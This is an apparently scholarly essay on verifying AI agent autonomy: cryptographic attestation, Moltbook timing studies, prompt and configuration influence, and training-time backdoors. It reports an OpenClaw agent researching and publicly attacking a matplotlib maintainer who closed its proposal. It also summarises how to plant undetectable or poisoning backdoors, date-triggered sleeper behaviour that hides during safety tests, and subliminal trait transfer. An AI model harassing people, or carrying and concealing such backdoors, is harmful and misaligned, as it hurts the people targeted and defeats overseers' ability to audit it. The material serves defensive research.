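Grigor and colleagues designed VET, their system for checking agents, on the assumption that the host is fully malicious. The host may replace the model, tamper with inputs, and invent, suppress or selectively reveal outputs. They also assume that the host cannot break standard cryptography and that outside services, including the model provider, work as they should.

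A verifier begins with an *Agent Identity Document*, which lists the agent's model and tools, the code that prepares requests and interprets answers, and a method for checking each component. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity. For a model on someone else's servers, Grigor and colleagues favour a *Web Proof*. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the provider, so that neither can complete it alone. The host sees the conversation without revealing it to the notary, who signs a commitment to its contents when it ends. The host can then prove that the provider gave a particular answer to a particular request, while hiding passwords and other private parts. The agent does not have to run in an enclave.

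Grigor and colleagues report that this method achieves *authentication of outputs*, meaning that a verifier can check that an output came from a run of the agent described in the document. They distinguish this from *host-independent autonomy*, which would also require that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions through timing, suppression or other covert means. They call that goal aspirational and say that VET does not meet it. VET also does not guarantee that outputs eventually arrive (liveness). The host can delay, reorder or suppress them, and the proofs cover only the outputs it delivers.

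The gap between the two goals is easy to exploit. Suppose twenty people apply to the grants agent, each with an equal chance. A host who favours the cousin can run the selection repeatedly, discarding each result until the cousin wins. Each run gives the cousin a 5% chance, so the chance that he has won at least once is about 51% after 14 runs (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about 90% after 45. The payment is authentic, since the real agent produced it from the real applications, and its proof is valid, but the host has chosen the winner. The host of an enclave could do the same by restarting the program from an old copy of its stored state, unless the program can detect that the copy is old.

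To protect against stale outputs, Grigor and colleagues suggest timestamps or *randomness beacons*, which are public services that issue fresh random numbers at fixed times. A beacon could help here too. If the program based all its random choices on that week's number, and the model otherwise behaved predictably, every run on the same applications would pick the same winner. The host could still try runs that leave out some applications.

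Web Proofs usually add a modest delay. Grigor and colleagues report that a call with a proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call, but the delay grows as a conversation gets longer, because each request contains everything that came before. Across the five models they tested, the first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, with four of the five models above three. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds and the 32nd message with a proof took 6.6. Summarising older messages would limit the growth. Their demonstration agent, which trades cryptocurrency, needed 5.8 seconds for a decision with a proof. That delay would hardly matter to an agent that decides once a week, so the main obstacle to using VET for the grants agent is what it leaves unproved.

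### Judging autonomy from outside

Most agents come with no proof, so outsiders can only study how they behave. Li studied the timing of 226,938 posts from 55,932 Moltbook accounts over fourteen days, but only 18% of the accounts had posted often enough to classify. Under the definition above, uneven timing suggests that a history contains inputs from an operator, but it does not show whether those inputs changed what the agent posted.

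The evidence that timing reveals human involvement weakened as the study grew. In a first version, based on 91,792 posts, Li reported that the timing signal agreed with independent signs from content, ownership and the network of comments. In the larger dataset, it no longer agreed with content or ownership. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of an agent's behaviour, which may be right.

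The 44-hour outage remains Li's main check on the method, but it is an imperfect one. Li mainly argues that human-influenced accounts came back first. But to explain why the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% just before the outage to 47.9% after the restart, Li argues that automatic agents resumed before their owners did. These two claims about the order of return are hard to reconcile.

The outage may also have distorted the measure. Li's listed steps for the calculation remove gaps of less than a second but do not mention removing the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except while the site was down, would have about 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives about 1.02, just above Li's threshold for human influence, even though no human had intervened. If the agent had posted for only five days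 in total, some before the outage and some after, the ratio would be about 1.3. Any account that posted before the outage and returned soon after it must have such a gap. If the calculation included the outage, then the outage caused some of the irregularity among the first accounts to return.

#### Irregular machines

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ratio to a larger Moltbook dataset, but its authors interpreted the results very differently. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of the 40-day study, 99 had irregular timing, but their typical gaps were under four minutes and often under one. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. These accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, which makes the timing of automatic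 behaviour look very uneven.

This shows that irregular timing alone is poor evidence of human involvement. It does not directly overturn Li's percentages, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, and the 100 busiest accounts are not typical.

They also report that agents woke every 30 minutes by default, whereas Li assumed at least four hours between visits to the site. The difference matters because an agent need not post every time it wakes. If it posts with a fixed probability q at each waking, the ratio is √(1 − q), which falls below Li's threshold of 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four. An agent that posts less often would land in the uncertain middle group even with no human involved.

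#### Regular timing and hidden influence

Regular timing also does not show that an agent is free from interference, because someone else can rewrite its instructions without changing its schedule. Each time it woke, the standard Moltbook agent downloaded a checklist from the platform's server and followed it. The platform was therefore an operator of every such agent and could still change its instructions after launch. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions during their study. New limits on posting had immediate effects, and a March redesign of the checklist halved the number of daily posts.

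Owners could also affect their agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and found that 34.6% of the agents had published at least one personal detail about their owner that was missing from the agent's public profile, most often about the owner's work. In a hand-checked sample of the flagged posts, 12% were false alarms. Many of these agents also helped their owners with everyday tasks. An owner who asks her agent for help with her debts is not trying to steer its posts. But if the agent then mentions the debts on Moltbook, her request was interference by the exact definition, because deleting it from the history would have changed what the public saw. The study cannot establish how much of this information the agents received after joining the forum and how much they already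 had.

Li acknowledges that an owner could imitate an automatic agent by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that for any post an agent could produce on its own, an owner could have written private instructions beforehand that would lead to the same post at the same time. Text, timing, votes and replies are therefore compatible with both explanations, and no better detector can settle the matter for a single post. They allow a partial exception when an agent responds to unexpected news faster than a person could write and send an instruction, because the response was then probably its own. A slow response is not evidence either way.

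The argument proves less than it may seem to, because two explanations can both be possible without being equally likely. When an agent posts praise for a cryptocurrency its owner has just launched, instructions are a better explanation than coincidence. The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot see how the owner configured the agent, but they can if the agent is sealed, its prompt is published, and a measurement covers the prompt.

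## Influence through design and prompts

Non-interference compares histories that begin at launch, with the program P and its starting state held fixed, to test only whether an operator's later inputs change anything. But the developer who launched the grants agent chose both the program and the starting state. If she wants her cousin to get $1,000, she can try to build that result into them before launch.

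### Advance plans and feedback

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, distinguishes two ways of getting a result. In *open-loop* control, someone fixes all the actions in advance. For example, a heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, even if the house is already warm. In *feedback* control, each action depends on what has happened so far. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heater on only when the room is too cold.

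A sealed agent can use feedback, since it reads each week's applications before it picks a winner, but its developer cannot. She is like someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, locks the dial and leaves the country. The heating will keep the house at 20 degrees on a cold night, but she cannot turn it up when she hears that her house-sitter has a fever.

Game theory has an exact term for what she leaves behind. A player's *strategy* is a complete plan, which names an action for every situation she might face. If H is the set of possible histories and A the set of actions, a strategy is a function

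σ: H → A

For an agent that picks its words partly at random, σ gives the probability of each action instead. If a chess player wrote down a complete strategy and gave it to a clerk, the clerk could make the same moves she would have made, without her being there. Similarly, a running agent can carry out its developer's plan without her involvement. The enclave protects the plan, because nobody else can change it either.

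What she gives up is discretion. Let h be the history of applications and w whatever else she learns after launch. With a maintenance port, she can make the payment depend on both. Without one, it can depend only on h:

payment = f(h, w) with the port, and payment = σ(h) without it

If she knows at launch that her cousin will apply for money to build a skate park, a few words in the prompt may be enough, so she does not need the port. If she doesn't expect his application and it arrives in the third week, she can do nothing about it. Non-interference therefore prevents her from responding to events she did not foresee, but not from influencing those she planned for at launch.

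This loss is smaller with language models than with ordinary software, because a developer can state a general preference in a prompt instead of writing a rule for every kind of case. An instruction to favour her relatives, together with a tool for searching family records, would cover the cousin and even a niece born after the launch. But she cannot be sure how the model will apply the instruction in a case she never considered.

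### Which parts a measurement covers

She can put her plan into any of six parts of the agent.

| Part | How it could favour the cousin | Does a measurement normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Define public benefit as more sport for teenagers | Only through the prompt or code that states it |
| System prompt | Tell the model to prefer small towns like his | Yes, if it is in the measured files; no, if the program fetches it later |
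| Tools | Let an outside service score the applications | The code that calls the service, but not the service |
| Data sources | Use a ranking of needy districts that puts his first | The address of the ranking, but not its contents |
| Schedule | Open the web form for one hour a week, at a time he knows | The timetable, if it is in the code, but not necessarily the clock |
| Memory at start | Supply thirty invented past decisions that praise skate parks | Often not |

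The goal is the hardest of these to identify, because parts of it may never be stated in words. For example, a rule that pays one winner $1,000 a week already favours small, one-off projects over a library that needs $20,000 for its roof. A measurement covers the code that contains the rule, but a reader has to work out whom the rule helps.

Whether attestation covers the system prompt depends on where the developer puts it. In the dstack framework, on which tee_hee_he ran, three registers record the virtual hardware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up parameters, and a fourth records the application, according to Phala's *attestation fields*. The fourth includes a hash of the application's configuration file, and Phala's *verify your application* explains that this hash shows exactly which container images (packaged programs) the machine runs. zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, an audit of the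 framework, adds that the machine records the hash before it generates or receives its keys, so the agent has no secrets until its configuration is on record.

A prompt included in one of those images is therefore part of the measurement. But Phala also lets developers keep environment variables (short settings such as passwords and addresses) in a separate file and inject them into the machine. If a developer supplies the prompt that way, a verifier who checks only the configuration hash may learn nothing about the prompt's text.

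Starting memory is easy to overlook for a similar reason. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* warns that attestation measures the components a machine loads into memory at boot, not the programs or data on its disk. NVIDIA's design therefore encrypts the important parts of the disk. This keeps strangers out but does not protect against the developer, who wrote the thirty invented decisions before anyone encrypted them. Language models tend to imitate examples in a transcript, so these decisions might sway the model as much as an explicit instruction would.

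A developer can keep influencing a running agent through its tools and data sources. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of sealed hardware for agents, places external tools and services outside the trusted boundary. If the developer owns the service that scores applications, she can change the scores whenever she likes, so her influence is no longer prior influence. She is an operator again, and the agent fails the non-interference test even though its code never changes.

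### Published, secret and late prompts

If the developer publishes a measured prompt, anyone can read it, hash it and confirm that the agent started with it. In a simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, an attack that replaced an agent's prompt failed 27% of the time without this check, because the model itself refused, and failed every time with it. The approved hash came from the organisation that ran the agent, so the check can detect tampering with the developer's prompt but not a bad prompt that the developer wrote.

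She might instead publish only the hash. Verifiers then know that the agent started with some particular text and that she cannot later pass off a different text as the original, but they do not know what it says. Such secrecy can be justified. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes an enclave for public agencies that use a language model to help human panels assess grant proposals. The agency keeps the scoring rubric secret because applicants who knew it could tailor their proposals to the model and neglect the merits of their projects. An independent auditor can still check that the agency used the declared model, rubric and prompt template on the original submission.

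Bicakci cautions that this does not establish that the decision is good. For the grants agent, secrecy might even make matters worse, because the cousin could ask the developer what the rubric rewards while every other applicant would have to guess.

Verifiers learn the least about a prompt that arrives after the measurement. They know which program received it, but not what it says or whether another launch received the same one. Some designs supply the prompt late on purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does so to keep a developer's agent private. zkSecurity notes that applications can record data in dstack's fourth register while they run, so the program could hash a late prompt on arrival and add the result. Verifiers still couldn't read the prompt, but they could tell whether two launches received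 the same one and check its text if it were later disclosed.

The developer has the same three options for the other parts. She can publish the agent's starting memory, commit to it with a hash or load it later, with the same consequences. For a data source that changes every week, she can publish a copy of what the agent read each time, but she cannot hash it all before launch.

### Choosing among launches

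The developer may not need to write anything suspicious. Suppose the grants program begins by having the model draft scoring criteria, which the program posts publicly, stores in memory and uses from then on. Because the model's wording is partly random, each launch produces different criteria. In 5% of launches, the criteria favour outdoor sport for teenagers, and therefore the cousin.

An honest developer launches the agent once and has a 5% chance of getting criteria like that. A dishonest one launches 60 copies in private, reads all the criteria and keeps a copy she likes. The chance that at least one of the 60 favours her cousin is

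1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer deletes all but one of the 60 copies and announces the one she kept. All 60 ran the same program with the same prompt, so they had the same measurement, and the remaining copy's quote is valid. That copy also passes the non-interference test, because no operator has sent it anything since its launch. The developer has to choose a copy only once, whereas the host who reruns a weekly selection until the cousin wins has to cheat every week.

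How the public should interpret a favourable agent depends on how many copies its developer launched. Suppose one developer in ten would launch 60 copies and select among them, while the other nine would launch just one. Among 1,000 developers, about 95 would get a favourable agent through selection and 45 through luck. So if an agent favours its developer's cousin, the odds are about two to one that the developer selected it. The quote doesn't change these odds, because it would look the same either way.

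Phala's list of fields shows that the fourth dstack register includes a unique identifier for each instance. The identifier distinguishes that instance from any others, but it is not a serial number, so it does not show whether others existed.

A public commitment before the program first runs would do better. The developer could announce the measurement in advance and write the program so that it first enters its new public key in a public register, and drafts its criteria only after confirming the entry. If donors fund only registered agents and she launches 60 copies, they will see 60 entries. If the program drafted before registering, she could discard 59 drafts without donors knowing.

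*Verifying TEE Applications* (2026) describes existing smart contracts that keep a lasting public record of the approved hashes for dstack's components. They record software versions, but a similar contract could record individual launches.

A randomness beacon can stop a host from rerunning the weekly choice. It could also remove the benefit of relaunching, as long as the commitment named in advance which beacon number the program would use for drafting.

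Neither measure stops her from selecting among designs. Before she announces anything, she can try 60 prompts on her own computer, with an application like her cousin's among the test cases. She can then publish the prompt that most favours that application while still sounding neutral. A register of launches would not include these trials, because they don't need an enclave.

### How far configuration changes behaviour

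All of this assumes that the developer's choices shape what an agent does. On Moltbook, those choices go into configuration files, chiefly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. *When Agents Talk* concludes that the human creator determines the agent's beliefs and the topics it takes up through these files, and calls the result "delegated agency". This is a reasonable inference from how the files work, but the study did not measure their effect.

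In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on the forum Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. The agents used OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Moltbook agents normally run on. Five of them had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md, a file that OpenClaw inserts into the system prompt. One of the five kept the default file.

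| SOUL.md | Average words per post or comment | Questions, relative to sentences | Phrases of disagreement, relative to sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9 | 0% | 3% |
| Mirror | 84 | 5% | 8% |
| Default | 92 | 8% | 11% |
| Contrarian | 122 | 23% | 33% |
| Explainer | 261 | 6% | 11% |

Changing one text file made the average contribution up to 28 times as long. Changing the model while keeping the default file had a smaller effect, with averages between 92 and 216 words.

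These are large differences, but the files specified more or less what the researchers then measured. Oracle's file contained instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions. The prompt that woke these agents also included a reminder to follow their SOUL.md personality. There was only one agent for each personality, so nobody knows how much two Oracles would have differed. The experiment is good evidence that agents keep to instructions about style for hundreds of sessions, even among strangers on a live forum, but weaker evidence about decisions that a file does not mention, such as whose project deserves $1,000.

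Wilson and colleagues gave another agent, Ghost, cautious operating rules. It was to prefer short responses, think carefully before joining new communities and keep no memory between sessions. Yet its contributions averaged 93 words, slightly more than the default agent's, and it took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without a memory it could not become attached to particular communities, though the result may also have been chance. Either way, a developer who wrote those rules to get a terse agent that stayed in one place would have influenced the agent without getting what she wanted.

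### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-known case of a configuration with unexpected results occurred in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. The agent had proposed a change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then searched through his past contributions and personal information. In a long blog post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom".

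The operator later came forward anonymously and, as The Shamblog reports, described the project as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to set its own reminders and to blog often about its work. After that, they say, they mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the usual answer was something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. (Read literally, one clause of the statement admits to telling the agent what to say, but the operator probably left out a "not".)

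They also released the agent's SOUL.md, which begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The file also has instructions to hold strong opinions, support free speech and refuse to stand down when right. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and even has an instruction not to be an asshole.

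The file's omissions may matter as much. The default SOUL.md that Wilson and colleagues reprint includes instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's version contains neither instruction. It has two rules of conduct and adds that everything else is "fair game". The comparison is not exact, because the default comes from an April release and may have changed since February. Still, the operator kept telling the agent not to ask, and its instructions contained little to stop it from publishing.

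The operator may not have written the combative lines. The file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Shambaugh thinks some lines, with their spelling mistakes, sound human and others sound like AI. If the agent added the worst lines, a measurement at launch would have covered a milder file than the one in use during the attack. An editable prompt is part of the agent's memory, so verifiers need a signed log of every change as well as the original hash. Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting their agents edit SOUL.md.

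Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human was responsible. His evidence for autonomy is a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long, researched posts that appeared faster than a person could have written them. But he also notes that the operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout and waited six days before coming forward. If the agent had run in a working enclave with no channel for its operator, outsiders could have ruled out the last two possibilities. The enclave would not have prevented the attack if, as Shambaugh thinks most likely, the agent wrote it without direction.

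### What inspection can find

Defenders of sealed agents can rightly reply that people can inspect a published prompt but not a hidden operator. If the grants agent's prompt includes a preference for small towns, a donor who objects can read it and keep her money. The preference also applies to every applicant from the first week to the last, whereas a hidden operator could behave well for a year and then intervene once. An ordinary Moltbook agent offers neither benefit because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, its configuration files are on its owner's private machine, where other users cannot see them.

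People who read a prompt may still misjudge its effects. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes the general point that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". Someone who had read MJ Rathbun's file in advance might have expected rudeness, but probably not a researched attack on a named volunteer. The text also doesn't show why its author chose it. "Prefer projects for teenagers in towns of under 5,000 people" looks like ordinary policy to anyone who doesn't know that the author has a cousin who fits that description. The effect of any sentence depends on the model's weights, which the developer may also have influenced.

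Testing can reveal more than reading. If the prompt and model are both public, anyone can run them on invented applications, and a large bias is not hard to confirm. Telling a 30% chance from an 80% chance takes only about 15 runs of each version, while detecting a difference of one percentage point with the same error rates takes tens of thousands. Knowing what to compare is harder, because a tester doesn't have the developer's knowledge that skate parks matter and has to guess which of an application's countless features might be getting special treatment.

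The guessing becomes much easier after the cousin has won. An investigator who learns of the family connection can rerun that week's applications, changing the cousin's age, town and project one at a time to see which made the difference. She needs the actual prompt for this, so if it is secret, she would have to get it from the developer or an auditor. If a hidden operator had told the agent whom to pay, rerunning the published prompt would show only that the cousin's win was surprising.

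## Influence through training

To rerun the cousin's application, an investigator needs the agent's model as well as its prompt. Suppose the developer of the grants agent has published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. The investigator can hash the published file and compare the result with the measurement. If they match, she has exactly the model that picked the cousin, but she still doesn't know who set the weights or whether anyone set them to favor skate parks.

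### What a hash of the weights identifies

A hash identifies a file. Allen and colleagues note that an organisation can publish the hashes of its models so that users can tell whether they have an unmodified copy, but that knowing which model is running does not establish that it is trustworthy. A hash also doesn't measure how similar two models are, so a mismatch could mean that someone compressed the model to save memory or trained it to favour a relative.

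A match with a well-known release is more informative. If a company published the same file a year before the developer thought of her agent, she cannot have *fine-tuned* it for that agent (trained the finished model further on her own examples). The investigator's questions about training then concern the company.

A match with an obscure model is much weaker evidence. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. The developer could fine-tune a model, upload it under another name and then use it for her agent as if someone else had made it. Or she could test a hundred strangers' models in private and keep the one that showed the strongest preference for skate parks, just as she might select among launches.

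### Tastes and triggers

A model picks up tastes and values from the texts it learns from and from the feedback people give on its answers. This ordinary influence affects every user. Training can also plant a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Either kind of influence can come from the company that trained the model, the developer who launched the agent, or an outsider.

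| Who | Ordinary influence | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Rewards answers that praise youth sport | Hides a trigger in the weights it releases |
| The launching developer | Fine-tunes the model on invented grants to skate parks | Fine-tunes it to favour any application with a certain phrase |
| An outsider | Fills the web with praise for skate parks | Puts poisoned pages online before the company collects its data |

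All six happen before launch, so a proof of independence excludes none of them.

The company has never heard of the cousin and probably doesn't care who gets $1,000, but it may care a great deal about other subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, describes tests of two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. An agent that gave grants to journalists would inherit any such bias from its model, whatever its developer wanted.

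Ordinary influence is easier to find than a backdoor, because the comparisons that can expose a biased prompt also work on a biased model. These comparisons don't detect a backdoor unless the tester happens to include its trigger.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

The obedient program described earlier had its rule about signed commands in the control loop, where anyone reading the code carefully would find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to put a similar rule inside the model.

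They consider *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. The grants model would be one if the program asked it for a yes or no on each application. An honest trainer uses a procedure called Train, while a dishonest one uses Backdoor, which returns a model and a secret key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to alter any input very slightly and change the model's answer. In their example, the trainer of a bank's loan model secretly sells applicants advice on which details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

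The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of model. If M comes from Train and M̃ from Backdoor, then for every test D that runs in a feasible time

|Pr[D(M) = alarm] − Pr[D(M̃) = alarm]| ≈ 0

A test that flags 5% of honest models therefore also flags about 5% of backdoored models. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can examine. A tester with *query access* can only send inputs and read the answers, while one with *full access* also has the weights and the training data.

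#### Query access only

To defeat a tester with query access, the trainer takes any classifier M and adds a component that checks digital signatures. The new model treats every input as a message m followed by a possible signature s:

M̃(m, s) = the answer the trainer wants if s is a valid signature of m, and M(m, s) otherwise

As with the obedient program, a tester without the secret key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two models differ. She also cannot learn how to make such inputs from examples, because a signature depends on the whole message, so one that worked for one application will not work for another.

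The signature does have to fit somewhere it won't be noticed. A common type is 512 bits long, which would fit in the cents column of a 78-line budget.

The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, so it gives little reason to doubt the result.

#### Full access

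Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from people who can read the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to find there. An auditor who found it could reject the model, but nobody without the key could produce an input that sets off the checker.

For a guarantee against full access, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to much simpler models. One type uses *random Fourier features*. Its first layer combines the input x with random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ that training never changes. Training sets only the weights wᵢ in the second layer:

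answer = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

A dishonest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to the input x then shifts every cosine term by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

Distinguishing this distribution from real noise would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers also rely on such problems being hard. A second construction, for another simple type of network, relies on the difficulty of finding a *planted clique*, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

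The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. She can run the right code on the right data, and even disclose the numbers she drew, without revealing the backdoor.

This stronger result applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and a random first layer, which are very different from modern language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the Fourier model even better than the key does, so the backdoor hidden in that model gives the trainer no power that others lack.

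### Secret weights and public weights

If an agent's weights are secret, or its model runs on a provider's servers as tee_hee_he's did, the public can only query the model. The signature construction then applies to any yes-or-no decision the model makes, and no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor.

For an agent with public weights, the issue is whether the full-access result extends to language models. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, come closest to showing that it does. They use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that it still works but its code is incomprehensible. To reach language models, they add steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues regard this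 type of obfuscation as far from practical. The proof also assumes that honest trainers scramble their models, but a verifier could refuse any agent whose model is scrambled.

Eggen and colleagues mention another construction, by Draguns and others, which writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Nobody can trigger it without the key, even with full access to the model, but it does not achieve full-access undetectability.

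Image models have seen more progress. Choudhary and colleagues prove that they can hide a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, three established detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. But the method masks the change by adding random noise to the weights, and the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training does not produce such noisy models. Their own attack avoids the noise, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect it.

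Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee that a backdoor is hard to detect. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish their backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. The key lets its holder change an input greatly while the network treats it as almost the same as the original. The method requires a random first layer that training doesn't change, which ordinary language models don't have.

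No theorem yet shows that a backdoor in an ordinary language model can stay hidden from everyone who reads the model's weights. That is a good reason to prefer agents with public weights. Even so, real language models might have backdoors that no one can find.

### How few documents it takes

A person who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't have to train the model, because companies collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can add pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many pages an attacker would need.

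Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

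The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up about one part in 600,000 of the training text. In these experiments, success depended only on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack. The number of poisoned examples also roughly determined success when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger.

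The developer of the grants agent could therefore have influenced a model that a large company trained, if she put the right pages online early enough. But the study doesn't show that she would succeed. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and teaching a model to prefer one applicant may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

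#### What poisoning cannot do

Someone who can only poison data also cannot plant a backdoor as strong as the signature construction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training on those examples gives the model the backdoor, anyone else with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check would be, the model will not learn it either.

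Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger or restrict a trainer who writes the weights directly.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

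In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One trigger was the current year in the system prompt, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the bad behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests when they were not.

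These models are old now, and the researchers added the backdoors on purpose, so the study does not show how often backdoors arise in practice. The date trigger still matters for sealed agents, because nobody has to send it. If the grants program puts today's date in its prompt, a model could treat all applicants fairly until 1 January and then favour skate parks, and the agent would still pass the non-interference test.

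### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes became obsessed with them too, and even answered in phrases like "Purrfect!"

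Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect may be narrower than it first seemed, but a developer with a small budget would use LoRA. She could prompt a teacher to favor skate parks, publish a million numbers as her fine-tuning data and invite anyone to inspect them. Nobody has shown that this would sway a grant decision, but an inspector could not tell whether it would, even after reading every number.

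### Detection in 2026

Researchers can now find many backdoors they would have missed a few years ago. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several methods, including Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts such examples, looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, such as a date or a combination of facts.

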